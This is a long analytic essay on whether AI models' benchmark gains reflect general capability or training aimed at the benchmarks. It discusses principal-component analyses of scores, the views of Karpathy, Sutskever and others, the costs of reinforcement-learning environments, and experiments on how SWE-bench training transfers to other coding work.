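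In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the data behind the index. Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, with SWE-bench Verified at 0.23. Filling in missing scores this way may have made the results look more consistent across benchmarks than they are.

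Other data gave larger shares. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests creative work in six domains, one factor explained 81.5% across 83 models. In human intelligence tests, one factor usually explains 40% to 60%. Krakauer's first component explained 90% before the correction for release date and 77% after. These shares depend heavily on which benchmarks are included, so the differences between them mean little.

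Predicting hidden scores is a harder test than explaining variance, because the predictions can be wrong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and found that two factors predicted them best. All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first factor. The researchers also predicted scores for 27 models, using only data from models released earlier and five known scores for each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, counting the five known scores as exact.

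Their most useful result for the general view is that predictions of a benchmark's scores didn't get detectably worse or better when they hid every other benchmark in its category, a test they ran for each of 43 benchmarks. If models were good at coding benchmarks only because developers had trained them on coding, hiding the other coding benchmarks should have made the predictions worse. Removing closely correlated benchmarks did make predictions worse, but those were evidently not always benchmarks on the same subject.

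The predictions are less impressive for telling good models apart. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used them to rank pairs of models, they got 92.1% right if the models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, but 83.8% once they counted every pair that wasn't tied. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured how many dimensions the scores have with

effective dimensions = (sum of the components' variances)² ÷ (sum of their squares)

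This number is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variation, and equals the number of benchmarks if all components are the same size. On 12 benchmarks, it was 2.11 for 295 models and 4.80 for the stronger half of them, because the gap between strong and weak models had been hiding other differences. Some of the extra dimensions are probably noise, though, since random error makes up more of the variation when models are close in ability. On another set of 31 benchmarks, which included coding and agent tasks, the number fell from 7.12 for all 49 models to 5.71 for the strongest.

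### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham gives two possible explanations for the dominant component. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so all a developer can do is raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each of many separate abilities needs its own work, and developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

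One general capability and many separately trained skills would produce about the same table of scores, because training on every tested task makes scores correlate even without transfer between tasks. If three companies put 1, 2 and 4 units of effort into each of ten separate skills, their models will rank in the same order on all ten tests, and PCA will show one dominant component.

Psychologists have had a similar argument for more than a century. Krakauer traces it to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests correlate and proposed that a general intelligence lies behind them. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations would also arise if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small processes. In one respect, the case for a single cause is weaker for AI models than for people, because developers know the benchmarks in advance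 and build each model to beat the last one, whereas parents don't budget for each part of an intelligence test.

There are precedents for both narrow skill and general capability. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. They are the best precedent for general capability, but that progress came mainly from larger models and more text, while newer gains depend much more on reinforcement learning. Krakauer's figures are weak evidence that this change matters. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason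 at length, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

Burnham's second component had its largest positive weights on tests of office work in a simulated company, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio. Its largest negative weights were on video questions, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It seemed to describe a model that was good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. On seeing it, a colleague of Burnham's said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

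Burnham took this as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But the component was only borderline significant compared with random data of the same shape, and Burnham says the evidence is not very strong. Strong general ability is also compatible with smaller differences in emphasis, just as two equally intelligent students may choose different subjects.

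Burnham considered developers' spending on specialised RL environments better evidence. Developers would have less reason to buy so many if training on a few improved performance on everything. This evidence is not conclusive, since a company might buy environments for every industry and find that each one helps with the others. Burnham suggests checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general component, though outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual for a model.

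Burnham expects capabilities to keep rising in all areas even in the contingent world, as long as continued investment lets developers pay for each gain.

### Does agentic coding separate from the rest?

Coding scores differ a little from what general capability would predict, mostly depending on which company made the model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the single-number model predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which asks a model to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

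Epoch AI has since made separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Each one keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates a model's capability from that domain's benchmarks alone (*Domain-specific ECI*). A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its other results suggest. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models did better at software engineering than their general index implied, across most generations. They did worse at mathematics, but that gap may be closing, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within 1 point of their general index.

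A coding lead that lasts for several generations is unlikely to be noise. The narrowing gap in mathematics could mean that the company started working on a subject it had neglected, or that a general ability was catching up. These indices can't show whether coding is improving faster than mathematics, because Epoch scales both to rise at the same overall pace as its general index.

When researchers fit more than one ability, they don't consistently find an agentic-coding axis. Burnham's second factor, Claudiness, had agentic tasks and mathematics on opposite sides, but SWE-bench Verified was not among the benchmarks with the largest weights on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor put coding and long-document benchmarks on one side, and agentic web search and competition mathematics on the other. The lack of a consistent agentic-coding axis may be partly because several of the coding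 tests in their newer analysis ask for short functions and don't require an agent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite research that links the second factor to how much a model trained on the kind of task a benchmark measures, which would mean the factor partly reflects developers' choices.

Krakauer's analysis doesn't settle the matter either. After the general component was removed, short programming problems grouped with school arithmetic, and competition mathematics with difficult science questions, but none of the five benchmarks tested agentic coding. Wang's 12 benchmarks included no coding at all. The few studies that do include agents are missing many scores, because developers mostly report different benchmarks for different models. Only 23.3% of the cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table had a score.

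Naming the axes also requires caution, because if two axes fit a table of scores, any rotation of them fits equally well. "General capability plus Claudiness" and "agentic work plus mathematics and vision" could therefore describe the same scores with the same accuracy. PCA gives the first description because, by convention, it puts as much variance as possible into one component. Showing that agentic coding is a separate ability requires evidence besides the scores, such as an experiment that trains one ability and checks whether the other changes.

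## The view that scores mostly reflect what was trained

People who think scores mostly reflect what was trained argue mainly from how developers work, because the scores alone can't show why they rose. A developer chooses the tasks a model trains on, knows which benchmarks customers will look at, and wants good numbers on release day. Scores would rise under those conditions even if the model got better at little else.

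### Every benchmark comes with a grader

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025). A benchmark needs an automatic way to check answers, and a task with an automatic check can also be used for reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore train for a benchmark almost as soon as it appears, without using the test questions. According to Karpathy, teams at AI labs build environments close to the benchmark in "embedding space", the model's internal representation, where similar tasks are near one another. They also train on artificial practice problems, which he considers a weaker form of the same thing. The model then improves sharply on tasks like those in the benchmark. Karpathy called training on the test set "a new art form", and asked what it would look like to beat every benchmark without reaching artificial general intelligence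 (AGI), AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.

For SWE-bench, the neighbouring tasks are bug fixes in other Python projects, such as those in R2E-Gym.

Karpathy thinks most of the progress in 2025 came from RL on checkable tasks, which labs ran for much longer on models of about the same size. Those gains should be concentrated in tasks where a program can check the work. In a 2026 talk, part of which appears in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that users "fly" when their task resembles something RL covered and struggle when it lies outside the training data. As an example, Karpathy said GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 because of the data OpenAI had trained it on.

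Karpathy also calls the rewards in this kind of training "non-gameable". That is too strong for coding, because many tasks in the Arctic-SWE audit gave full reward to a wrong fix. A model trained on such tasks may not learn the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Strong test results beside weaker work

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said he was puzzled that models do very well on hard evaluations while their economic impact seems far behind. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the programmer points that out, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

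Sutskever offered two explanations. The first, which Sutskever called the more whimsical, is that RL may make models too single-minded. The second is that developers have to choose every RL environment, whereas they choose little in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, because they use all the text they can get. Sutskever thinks that people who want a good launch inadvertently ask what RL training would help with the evaluations. Patel remarked that researchers who focus too much on evaluations are the real reward hackers.

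Choosing environments this way would do no harm if models drew general lessons from them. Sutskever's explanation therefore also depends on models generalising badly, and he thinks they generalise "dramatically worse than people". Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and walking, but it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. People learn those quickly and reliably too, so Sutskever concludes that they have a better way of learning.

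Sutskever illustrated the point with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more extreme. However, the first student gives up 10,000 hours of other learning, while a developer can pay to train a model on contest problems and a great deal else. The analogy works only if practice in one area helps little in others, which is the point in dispute.

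Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had told a similar story in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Two children of equal aptitude take an exam, one fresh from the jungle and the other coached for it by their parents since birth. The coached child easily does better, even if every question is new to them. Millidge then compares two open models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3. Their architecture and training setup are practically identical, but Qwen3 is vastly better on benchmarks, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to data aimed at the abilities people measure.

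Millidge admits that this rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposes an experiment to test it. A 2022 model design and a 2025 design would each be trained on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with computing power held fixed, to see whether the newer design or the newer data brings the gains. Even if the gains clearly came from the data, the main question would remain open, because better data might teach a model to program well in general or only prepare it for the benchmarks.

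Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Like Burnham, Patel drew a conclusion from such spending. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that there would be no point in teaching models Excel beforehand if they could soon learn on the job, so developers who think the teaching is worth paying for must expect models to keep learning poorly on the job.

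Patel considers the obvious answer that teaching a common tool once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals but thinks most jobs depend on local skills. A biologist Patel met has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher there said a model could easily be trained to do that. But no laboratory would build a training pipeline for each such judgement when the laboratory next door prepares slides differently. This is a good argument that developers can't train for every job one skill at a time, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation, because it would make sense for a company to buy environments for common tools under either view.

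### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

This view takes its concepts from *On the Measure of Intelligence* by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019). The paper distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from how efficiently the system acquires skill. It defines intelligence as that efficiency over a range of tasks, after allowing for the system's priors (what is built into it), its experience (how much practice it had) and how far the tasks differ from that practice.

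People reasonably take a strong chess player to be intelligent, because the player must have used general abilities to learn the game. The inference fails for a machine, since engineers can write the knowledge in or supply as many practice games as they like. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's benchmark, says that with unlimited training data, developers can "buy" skill, which masks how well the system generalises.

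Suppose two models each score 60% on a bug-fixing benchmark, one after practising on 500 repairs and the other after 50,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's measure, and it is the better choice for unfamiliar work.

Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of abstract puzzles that require little knowledge beyond what people are probably born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition tied closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that puzzle. Karpathy's argument also applies to ARC, because it has an automatic grader and developers can write similar puzzles.

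Efficiency is also a stricter standard than general capability. A developer could train a model on so many kinds of work that it did well on nearly everything customers asked, including some tasks it wasn't trained on. Chollet could still call the model an inefficient learner, but that wouldn't matter to most customers.

### The meaning gap

While Karpathy and Sutskever explain how a score can rise, Shibaev and colleagues examine how people interpret it. They use "meaning gap" for the mismatch between what a benchmark measures and the general coding ability that people infer from it. Their example is Qwen3-Coder, a 2025 model whose developers reported results on eight coding tasks, five of them issue repair much like SWE-bench, and described the results as exceptional performance in coding and agentic work. An independent blog then compared the model's 67% on SWE-bench with GPT-4.1's 54.6%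 and declared that Chinese models were winning. Each step is understandable, but the blog's conclusion about a country's AI industry rested on a 12-point lead in one kind of repair.

Psychologists call the underlying problem one of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people use it to measure. A SWE-bench score can rise for several reasons, and there is no standard way to tell which one applied. Shibaev and colleagues think the problem is worst in academic papers on post-training, because researchers there often can't afford to run more than one or two benchmarks. In their experiments, open models trained on SWE-bench-style repairs mostly did no better on other coding tasks.

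Developers of leading models also report few coding results. The GPT-5 model card gave two. Scores may not distinguish the top models. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week of February 2026, with tiny differences on the main benchmarks. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, their behavior in use, especially over long tasks, distinguished them.

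SWE-bench made up for the narrowness of HumanEval, a set of short function-writing exercises, but Shibaev and colleagues think the field corrects itself too slowly. Researchers raised concerns about leaked answers and weak tests in SWE-bench in 2024, and it was still the most popular benchmark of its kind two years later. If Karpathy is right, replacing a benchmark also helps only for a short time, since the new one has a grader too.

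### What should follow if training explains the gains

If scores mostly reflect what was trained, ability should be uneven, with peaks where developers can grade work automatically and repeat it easily. Karpathy called this "jagged intelligence". *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Indian Express, 2026) describes two much-discussed cases from 2025. AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. A few months later, several chatbots recommended walking when a software engineer told them a car needed to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive.

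Uneven ability is good evidence for this view only if it follows the training, because any machine will have strengths and weaknesses that look odd beside a person's. The slow progress of computer use, in which a model operates websites and programs through the screen, is better evidence. Patel points out in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that it is easy to check whether an order went through, so computer use should have advanced as fast as coding. But a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, whereas Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. Developers therefore have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour. Patel allows for other causes, such as the scarcity of good visual training data.

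If scores mostly reflect what was trained, gains should also shrink quickly on tasks unlike the trained ones, and scores should jump on whichever benchmark becomes popular. Scores on SWE-bench Pro did rise quickly after its release, though leaked answers and faulty tests complicate that case. A speaker for Epoch AI offers GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as a counterexample. Experts wrote it in late 2023, and models saturated it only about two years later. Two years isn't obviously slow, since models needed about three to master SWE-bench.

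### Replies, and where the views part

Shibaev and colleagues concede the main point for the opposing view, which is that leading models improve on many benchmarks at once, including ones unrelated to code. Their own findings of narrow gains come from smaller models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions support the same conclusion. But training for all the popular benchmarks at once would also produce broad gains, as in Burnham's contingent world, so only results on a benchmark that no developer had trained for could distinguish between the views.

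Success on newly written tasks, another common reply to this view, rules out memorised answers but not trained-in skill. The Olympiad problems were new, but developers train heavily on competition mathematics, and the coached child in Millidge's story also does well on questions it has never seen. An unfamiliar kind of task is therefore a more useful test than new questions of a familiar kind.

The programmer Simon Willison asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a subject he chose because it is absurd enough that training data would be unlikely to contain it. According to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, Karpathy, who joined Anthropic in May 2026, considers this informal test nearly maxed out. Models may have become better at drawing in general, or developers may have noticed the test and trained for it. Asking for other animals on other vehicles would help to tell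 which. As a replacement, Karpathy had Claude Opus 5 turn a paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* into an animated 3D scene. It wrote 5,500 lines of code in about two hours, but made some mistakes because it could check its work only through screenshots. Nobody scored the result, but the task is very different from repairing a Python library.

Karpathy's working habits are also evidence that the gains reach real projects. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents "just don't work". By December, the month of the essay on benchmarks, agents were doing about 80% of Karpathy's coding, up from 20% in November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. So the skill carried over from training tasks to one expert's ordinary work, though programming is also what developers had trained hardest. Karpathy still complained that agents built on unchecked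 assumptions, didn't ask for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Test-based graders tend to miss these faults, since bloated code, for example, can still pass the tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the claims that models have had little economic impact and generalise poorly. In Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and that large companies adopt even useful tools slowly because of legal and security checks. Patel thinks people use slow adoption to excuse what models can't yet do, since firms hire new employees all the time and an AI should be easier to bring in. The revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but not whether the models are useful outside the kinds of work they were trained on.

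Amodei said that Anthropic builds environments to get a broad range of data, without trying to cover every skill, and already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with an automatic check to tasks without one. He gave no measurements, but the two views differ on this claim, and a developer could test it. The developer could train one copy of a model on checkable coding tasks alone, then ask experienced engineers to compare its design documents, blind, with those of a copy without that training. The engineers should clearly prefer the trained copy's designs if the gains are general, and see little difference if the gains are mostly trained in, no matter how much the two copies' SWE-bench scores differ.

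## The view that enough environments make the distinction unimportant

Some people expect this distinction to matter less as developers train models in more environments. In the strong form of the view, reinforcement learning across thousands of varied environments will begin to produce general capability, as pre-training on enough text did. In the weak form, models' skills will stay close to the tasks they were trained on, but developers can train them on nearly every task people will pay for. Either way, customers would get good work and have little reason to ask how the model learned to do it.

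### A GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for the strong form of this view in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They write for Mechanize, which sells RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

Barnett and colleagues take as their precedent GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before it, developers pre-trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, often better than the fine-tuned models. They thought that RL in 2025 was still at the earlier stage, with models practising narrow tasks in specialised environments and doing much worse outside them. They accept much of what Sutskever says about current models, but expect scale and variety in training to fix this weakness.

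Barnett and colleagues estimated how much practice would be required by starting from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person about six years of non-stop work. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ calculations. A budget comparable to a frontier model's pre-training, about 6 × 10²⁶, is a thousand times larger and would therefore require about 6,000 years of tasks. They round this up to the order of 10,000 years, comparable to the human effort that went into Windows Server 2008. This is an estimate of the practice needed to use up a large computing budget, and they rely on the analogy with GPT-3 to argue that broad generalisation would start at that point.

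To get so many tasks, they propose "replication training", in which a model reproduces an existing program from a detailed specification. A grader then only has to compare the two programs' behaviour. CodeMidas and the second MindForge pipeline use versions of this idea. Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests still take a lot of work and that engineers rarely need exact copies. They also doubt that replication training would lead to full automation of labour, because a model could write complex software and still be poor at high-level management.

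### What happens as environments multiply

"More environments" can mean several things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building new worlds with different rules. The strong form of this view depends mainly on new worlds. A hundred thousand Python bug fixes in one harness would add many tasks but little variety.

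The most direct evidence comes from small models. For *Agent-World* (2026), researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance used AI agents to build 1,978 environments, each a database with tools for working with it. As they increased the number of training environments from zero to the full set, the average score on four kinds of tool-use test rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains shrank after about 500 environments. *Agent World Model* (2026), a separate project, found that training on only 10 environments made a model much worse, probably because it overfitted to them. Training on 100 brought substantial gains, and 526 brought more.

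These results show that variety helps, but most of the tests resemble the training. MCP-Mark, one of the benchmarks, has agents operate real software through a standard tool interface. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter Agent-World model's score from 9.5% to 38.1% on the Postgres database part, while its score on the GitHub part stayed at 4.4%. One would expect this if the skill were confined to work like the training environments.

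The 8-billion-parameter model also improved on SWE-bench Verified and other coding benchmarks, although the researchers did not train it specifically for them. That is better evidence of general capability. But before the RL stage, they trained their models to imitate 40,000 attempts by a ByteDance model, which may explain some of the gain. EnvScaler-8B, a rival model trained in many artificial environments, did worse on SWE-bench Verified than the model it started from.

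For large models, the evidence is mostly the developer's own claims. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* attributes the model's post-training gains over the previous generation mainly to scaling up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive", and says that the company emphasised difficulty and generalisability over particular metrics. The accompanying chart averages the model's rank on five agent benchmarks, all of them close to tasks that a developer would think to train on. If Alibaba Cloud trained on every task it could think of, its results fit the weak form just as well.

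### Covering the valuable tasks

Chetan Rane, who runs the RL environment business at the data company Scale AI, doubts that variety will be enough. "There's proof that some amount of generalization happens," he says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). "But there are fundamental limitations." He sees labs' models diverging as each lab chooses which work to train for.

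The weak form is consistent with all of this. It amounts to Burnham's contingent world with the added claim that each skill is cheap enough to train separately. This claim is plausible partly because developers can reuse what they buy. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites for training agents, at about $20,000 each, and that such environments can be reused for later models. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) A developer can therefore recover the cost of an environment for a common office program across millions of users.

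Other products cost more to imitate. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000 each, compared with the usual $200 to $2,000. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

Developers also pay for the computing that each task uses. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that an attempt will soon take 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, each attempt costs $7.50. If a training run makes 64 attempts at a task, those attempts cost $480, and five runs over the task's lifetime cost $2,400. They conclude that it makes little sense to save money on tasks, because a developer that spends $2,400 on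 computing for a $100 task may waste most of that computing.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a much lower figure, $10 to $1,000 per task, because it assumes that a long attempt costs only $0.10 to $1. Part of the difference arises because Erdil and colleagues value computing at what a developer could have charged customers for it, which is more than the cost of running the chips. Their approach makes sense for a company that has more demand than it can serve, but it also favours expensive tasks, which Mechanize sells.

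Even large environment budgets are small compared with spending on computing. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It had reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in a year, which is $500 million per half-year, or about a twelfth of the computing figure.

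### What 100,000 tasks would cost

100,000 tasks cost $20 million at $200 each and $200 million at $2,000 each. Even the higher sum is about 3% of Anthropic's research computing costs for half a year, so the weak form looks affordable on price alone.

The sum excludes computing, which Erdil and colleagues estimate would add $240 million. If the quotes are for non-exclusive sales, exclusive rights would raise the higher figure to between $800 million and $1 billion. Some tasks will also be faulty, as many public ones were in the Arctic-SWE audit. A developer has to keep buying, because environments lose value as models improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees complained most about maintaining quality while managing a growing number of task writers, a problem that money doesn't easily solve.

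The example also assumes that 100,000 tasks are enough. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model. At that rate, 100,000 tasks would cover about four fields, which is far less than nearly all valuable work, unless other fields need far fewer tasks.

The gap is larger for the strong form. If each task would take a person eight hours, 100,000 tasks contain about 91 years of non-stop work, less than 1% of the 10,000 years that Barnett and colleagues have in mind. Reaching 10,000 years would take about 11 million such tasks and cost $2.2 billion to $22 billion. The strong form therefore needs either very long tasks or very cheap ones, and replication training is meant to supply such tasks in bulk. But two months after proposing it, the same three people predicted that labs would turn away from cheap, automatically generated tasks and pay experts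 to craft each task individually. Both predictions could come true only if builders find a way to produce good tasks in enormous numbers.

### Better environments may already be part of the trend

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the sudden jump that the comparison with GPT-3 suggests. In an essay, it replies to people who think that developers have so far used poor environments and that good ones will therefore make progress much faster. Redwood thinks that developers were already getting better environments in late 2024 and 2025, and that these account for a substantial part of the progress in that period. It argues that a steady trend consists of many such advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. It adds that more effort on environments takes effort away from other projects that may be nearly as productive.

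Redwood still expects environment quality to matter a great deal, and it accepts that the trend can break. It counts about two breaks in 20 years, one of which may be the scaling of pre-training, the precedent that Barnett and colleagues cite. Its argument is about the speed of progress, so it doesn't rule out RL producing general capability gradually, without a jump in the trend. The argument does make a rise in scores after a round of environment buying weaker evidence for the strong form, since scores would probably have risen anyway.

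### Work that has no data or no clean test

Tom Reed's objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) applies to the weak form as well, because learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that developers lack the data to let them practise most jobs. Code is unusual because the text on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of the steps. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

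Reed thinks simulation, the obvious solution, fails for two reasons. The builder of a simulation has to know what success looks like, and an AI can't judge that for a job it doesn't yet understand. In many jobs, success also depends on what customers, voters or opponents do, which nobody knows in advance. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finds the plans useless within minutes of starting. A developer cut off from the real economy could therefore keep raising its models' scores on checkable work without the models becoming good at much else.

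Reed calls part of this argument a guess and acknowledges that a lab could recreate parts of the economy at great expense. The argument is strongest for work such as negotiation and much weaker for expense reports and spreadsheets, which have answers that a program can check. Barber and Denain found that expense reports and spreadsheets are among the main areas of growth.

Reed's solution is to deploy models and learn from the results, which developers can already do. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks. The weak form can therefore extend to work that nobody can simulate, but only as fast as customers adopt the models and agree to share their data.

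Grading is difficult even where data exists, because tests tend to miss bad design. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes vendors hiring consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each attempt, for work such as slide decks. Rubrics allow RL on tasks that have no clean test, but they can also reward the wrong thing.

Some work has a clear result that is expensive to obtain. Kourabi and Patel say a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $64,000, compared with $480 for the coding task in Erdil and colleagues' calculation.

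### Environments built by AI

Supporters of either form can reply that AI will make environments cheap. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), four automated methods each used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 environments that passed verification, while about half of the candidates failed. At $15 per million tokens, each environment cost less than 50 cents, compared with at least $200 for most commissioned tasks.

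Redwood guessed in 2025 that AI might need about three more years to build high-quality environments mostly on its own, and expected the effect to grow gradually. By late 2026, ChinaTalk thought that a developer who waits too long to buy a slide-making environment might as well have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra make one. But the strongest models can already make slides, so AI-built environments will probably help weaker models catch up before they help the best models learn something new.

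Cheap environments may also be of poor quality. The Agent-World pipeline had an agent write each tool along with its tests and kept the tool if it passed more than half of them. A tool that gave wrong results in 40% of its tests could therefore end up in a training environment.

### What would count against each form

The strong form would be doubtful if scores on work unlike any of the training environments stopped rising while the number and variety of environments kept growing. It also implies that a model that has practised in 10,000 environments should need fewer tasks to learn an unfamiliar accounting program than one that has practised in 1,000. If developers need as many tasks to teach a model its tenth office program as its first, variety is not producing general capability.

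The weak form would be hard to defend if models stayed poor at work that developers had trained them for heavily. Slide decks are a good test, because developers can buy both the simulated software and the experts' rubrics. If professionals who had not helped write the rubrics still clearly preferred slides made by people, buying environments would not have been enough. Rising costs would also count against the weak form. Developers started with mathematics and code, which are easy to check. If each further kind of work costs much more to add than the last, they will stop long before they have covered nearly everything people will pay for.

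## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

The most direct test of whether skill transfers is to train a model on one kind of task and compare its scores on other kinds before and after. Several groups have done this with open models, which anyone can download and train further. Their results range from useful gains on quite different tasks to serious losses on closely related ones.

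### Seven models trained for SWE-bench

Shibaev and colleagues, mostly at the software company JetBrains, tested seven public models that other groups had trained on bug-fixing tasks in the style of SWE-bench. The tests covered other kinds of programming work in Django, the project that supplies nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If training for SWE-bench makes a model better at working in real codebases, the improvement should show up in this other Django work.

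Shibaev and colleagues made three tasks from 359 Django methods (functions that belong to a class). In generation, the model reads a file with one method missing and writes it from a description. In completion, it gets the first half of a method and writes the rest. In repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the error output from the failing tests, and has to find and fix the method. Django's test suite grades the answers. They also added 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest exercises. The models answered in a single reply, without a harness.

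The table gives each model's change in percentage points from the model its developers started with. The SWE-bench figures come from the developers' own reports.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
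| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench. On the other four tests, scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons, and no model improved on all four. Six of the seven models got worse at repair, even though it seems the most similar to SWE-bench, since both involve fixing broken code.

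Each model had one attempt per task, and one Django task is worth 0.28 points, so a 2.5-point change is nine tasks. Many of the small changes could be due to chance. The table is good evidence that the SWE-bench gains mostly failed to transfer. It is weaker evidence that the training did harm, except for the few very large losses.

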